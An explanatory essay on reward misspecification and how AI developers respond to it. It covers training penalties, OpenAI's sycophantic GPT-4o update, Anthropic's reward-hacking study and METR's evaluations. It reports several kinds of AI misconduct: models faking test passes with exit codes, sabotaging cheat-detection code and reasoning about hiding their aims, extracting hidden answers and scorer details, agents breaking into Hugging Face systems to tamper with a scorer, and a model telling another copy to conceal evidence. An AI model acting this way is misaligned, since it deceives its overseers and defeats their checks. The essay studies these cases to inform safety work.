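Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty with the same property. Training subtracts an amount proportional to

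(ln(π(token)/π_old(token)))²,

where π_old is the previous policy, not the original model. If a token becomes 1,024 times as likely in one step, the squared term is about 48. If it doubles in each of ten steps, the end result is the same but the terms add up to only 4.8. Splitting the change into still smaller steps makes the total smaller again, so the penalty discourages sudden changes and permits large gradual ones.

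Moonshot also ignores training signals from tokens whose probability has changed too much from the previous policy. It found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The instability arose partly because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities. Neither stabilizing training nor handling this mismatch has much to do with a misspecified objective.

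In the counselling and story-writing experiments by Baldo and colleagues, a KL regularizer failed to prevent a decline in quality. They used the regularizer from Kimi K2.5, which does not measure distance from the original model and so could hardly have stopped a slow drift towards the words "Okay" and "galactic". Their result is evidence against relying on this kind of limit, but weaker evidence against a penalty tied to a fixed base policy.

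Researchers are still revising these limits. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares an ordinary KL regularizer with DRPO, which scales the penalty on each token according to how much better or worse than average the response was. DRPO did better in all six experiments, but both methods used the same strength setting, and tuning the KL regularizer separately might have closed some of the gap.

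### What Moonshot rewards

Moonshot relies mostly on the reward to protect against exploitation. For reasoning tasks and tasks that involve acting in software, it uses rules that check the outcome. For visual tasks, it often gives partial credit. When a model counts objects, for example, its reward depends on how far its count is from the right one.

Moonshot uses language models to judge qualities that rules can't check, such as helpfulness, the right amount of detail and the appearance of a finished document. These judges also assess coding and search agents, supplementing the verified rewards. Moonshot gives the judges several alternative sets of criteria, suited to different tasks, to make them harder to exploit. As with the separate reports in Everitt and colleagues' model, this helps only if the judges don't share the same faults.

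Moonshot also limits how long a model may reason, but to save computation. Models trained under an earlier, rigid limit often couldn't make use of extra reasoning when they were later allowed more, so a limit on search can have a lasting effect on what a model learns. The company now alternates between phases with and without the limit, and enforces it only on problems that the model already solves often enough. This cut the length of responses by 25 to 30 per cent with a negligible effect on performance.

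### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

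Giving a useful signal more weight can favor flattery over candor. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback has a quarter of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.85 to 0.75. If it has half, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 to 0.7. This can happen even if the feedback is as accurate as before and right about most replies.

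Adding the signal was an attempt to improve the specification, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people's immediate approval was only part of what OpenAI wanted, and the new mixture gave it too much influence. The case therefore suggests that more information about what people want does not always bring the proxy closer to the true objective.

OpenAI's tests before release failed for a related reason. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But testing whether users like a model misses the same problems as rewarding it for being liked. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

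OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided to change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to refine its training techniques and build more guardrails for honesty. In the later account, it added plans to test for sycophancy before release and possibly run a trial phase with volunteers, and it committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good.

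None of these measures is a stronger limit on optimization. The closest is the return to the previous version, which discarded everything the model had learned from the update, good and bad. It worked as an emergency measure because OpenAI had an acceptable earlier model and two days of use were enough to reveal the problem.

### Cheating in Anthropic's coding environments

Anthropic came closer to a controlled comparison in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that made the test software record a pass.

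The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

They compared several remedies:

- Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
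- Ordinary safety training, with prompts that resembled chat, made the model behave well in chat but not in tasks where it acted on its own. More varied safety training worked better.
- Inoculation prompting, here a line in the training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time.

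The first two remedies improve what training rewards. Inoculation prompting instead changes what the model learns from being rewarded for cheating, without fixing the flawed reward or limiting how hard the model pursues it. The researchers suggest that a model learns to be a rule-breaker when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Khalifa and colleagues judged inoculation by how much cheating and how much honest work remained, so the two studies measure different benefits.

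These percentages don't estimate how often Anthropic's released models misbehave, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating would work. The study does give a reason to care about small faults in a verifier, because the damage can spread beyond the task that the verifier grades.

### Measuring a model that cheats

A flawed score also misleads the people who measure what a model can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used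 intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 40 hours each. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR discards the four attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Forty hours is therefore above the model's time horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second and below it under the third.

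No rule for scoring the cheating attempts can establish whether the model could have solved the four tasks honestly. Counting them as failures means assuming that it couldn't. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

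According to METR, the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might look more honest under clearer instructions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Agents can also target the scorer itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that the reason agents most often gave in their reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's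 scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

If that reasoning reflects the agents' motives, the incident is a severe case of a system pursuing a proxy. Making the scorer more accurate would not have removed the agents' incentive to study and alter it. Restricting what the agents could access would have mattered more, but the investigation's agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

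### How often expert-written tests are wrong

Whether it makes sense to rely on verifiers depends on how accurate they are. OpenAI's audits of two popular programming benchmarks provide some of the best available figures. Each task in these benchmarks is based on a change that programmers once made to a real project. The model has to make an equivalent change, and tests check whether it works. The benchmarks are used to evaluate models, not to reward them during training, so their error rates can't be applied directly to training rewards. But the audits show how accurate a project's own tests are when people adapt them to grade a model.

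OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers for each problem, and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4 per cent), or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

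The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was tests that required details the problem never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if its author had chosen another name. Another 18.8 per cent of the problems had tests that checked for extra features. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

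These tests underrate good work. The quantilizer's simplest guarantee rests on the assumption that a proxy never does this, and Moya and colleagues assume that a verifier accepts every correct response. Both assumptions often fail for tests like these. The audit could not show how often the tests also overrate bad work, because it covered only problems that the model had trouble passing.

Overly strict tests also reward the wrong ability, because a high score partly measures memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled the name of a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required that name, but the problem didn't clearly ask for it. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details or original solutions from some of the problems, so the models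 must have seen those problems in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a problem, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

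This audit did look for tests that accept incomplete work. The agents named this as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's problems (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4 per cent (about 69). The gap suggests that people who know what a feature should do are better at noticing what a test leaves out, or at least more willing to call it a fault. Automated audits may therefore miss more than half of the errors most useful to a model that is optimizing to pass the tests.

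The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the problems. If 30 per cent are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since only 70 per cent are sound. Some of these passes may be honest attempts that lenient tests accepted, or lucky guesses about vague requirements. Others came from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models were taking solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

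Restricting access is an obvious response. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog and so a weaker source, describes a test by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the commit history or the web in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

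Taken at face value, these figures mean that retrieval contributed to about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points under the restriction. The model could apparently solve most of those problems without copying. Cheating on a task is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do it, though METR's usual method assumes that a model that cheats lacks the ability. The restriction may also have blocked legitimate sources, such as documentation, which could account for some of the fall.

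### The reported fixes, sorted

The table below covers fixes that developers and evaluators have adopted, tested or announced.

| Fix | Family | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*: an answer check in place of a reward model | Improves the specification | The check is closer to what the developers want |
| *DAPO*: clipping | Limits extremity, one round at a time | It slows change but sets no fixed boundary |
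| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*: a penalty for leaving the previous policy | Limits extremity, one step at a time | Its main purpose is stable training |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*: several sets of criteria for judges | Improves the specification | No single judge's preferences dominate |
| OpenAI: a new system prompt for GPT-4o | Improves the specification | It tells the model more about the behaviour OpenAI wants |
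| OpenAI: restoring the earlier GPT-4o | Neither | It removes the faulty model without changing how OpenAI trains the next one |
| OpenAI: sycophancy tests and the power to block a launch | Neither | They decide which models reach users |
| Anthropic: preventing cheating during training | Improves the specification | Cheating no longer earns the reward |
| Anthropic: more varied safety training | Improves the specification | The reward covers more kinds of situation |
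| Anthropic: inoculation prompting | Neither | The model still cheats, but learns less from it about how to behave elsewhere |
| METR: counting cheating as failure | Improves the specification | It corrects the score, though only for cheating that METR detects |
| Cursor: sealing histories and restricting the web | Limits the search | It removes actions and leaves the tests alone |
| OpenAI: withdrawing its support for flawed benchmarks | Neither | It stops relying on a proxy without supplying a better one |

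Developers mostly change the specification in response to a particular failure, and they apply limits during training mainly to keep training stable. This may be because a targeted fix is the easiest response once a failure is public. A developer who knows that a model flatters people can test for flattery, whereas a stricter general limit would also reduce the update's good effects. Public documents also cover some companies in more detail than others, and the number of rows doesn't measure how often developers use a method.

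Several of the most practical measures neither limit optimization nor improve the objective. Developers expect some training runs to produce a bad model, so they use launch tests to catch it and rollbacks to replace it quickly. These measures suit failures that people can see and reverse, but they would do little against a model that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm.

### Why improvements are hard to attribute

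One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but showing that a fix worked requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Companies have little reason to keep a faulty version of a product running to make that comparison.

The GPT-4o update changed at least three things: the use of feedback, the use of memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that they may have contributed to the problem in combination. That explanation may well be right, but restoring the old model removed all three changes at once, so the recovery would have looked the same if memory had been the main cause. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have had to train and test a model for each of the eight possible combinations.

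Another difficulty is that the measure of success may change along with the system. A developer who adds a test for sycophancy will find more of it, even if the model has not changed. If a model is trained against a cheating detector, the developer may find less cheating because the model has become honest or has learned to avoid detection. METR has this worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, partly because OpenAI does not train on the model's written reasoning, since doing so would give the model an incentive to hide its intentions there. METR would be more concerned if later models misbehaved much less often, because the incidents OpenAI reported already included a model instructing another copy to conceal evidence.

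Outside investigators could settle some of these questions if they had access to the training process. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs that reinforced it, and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
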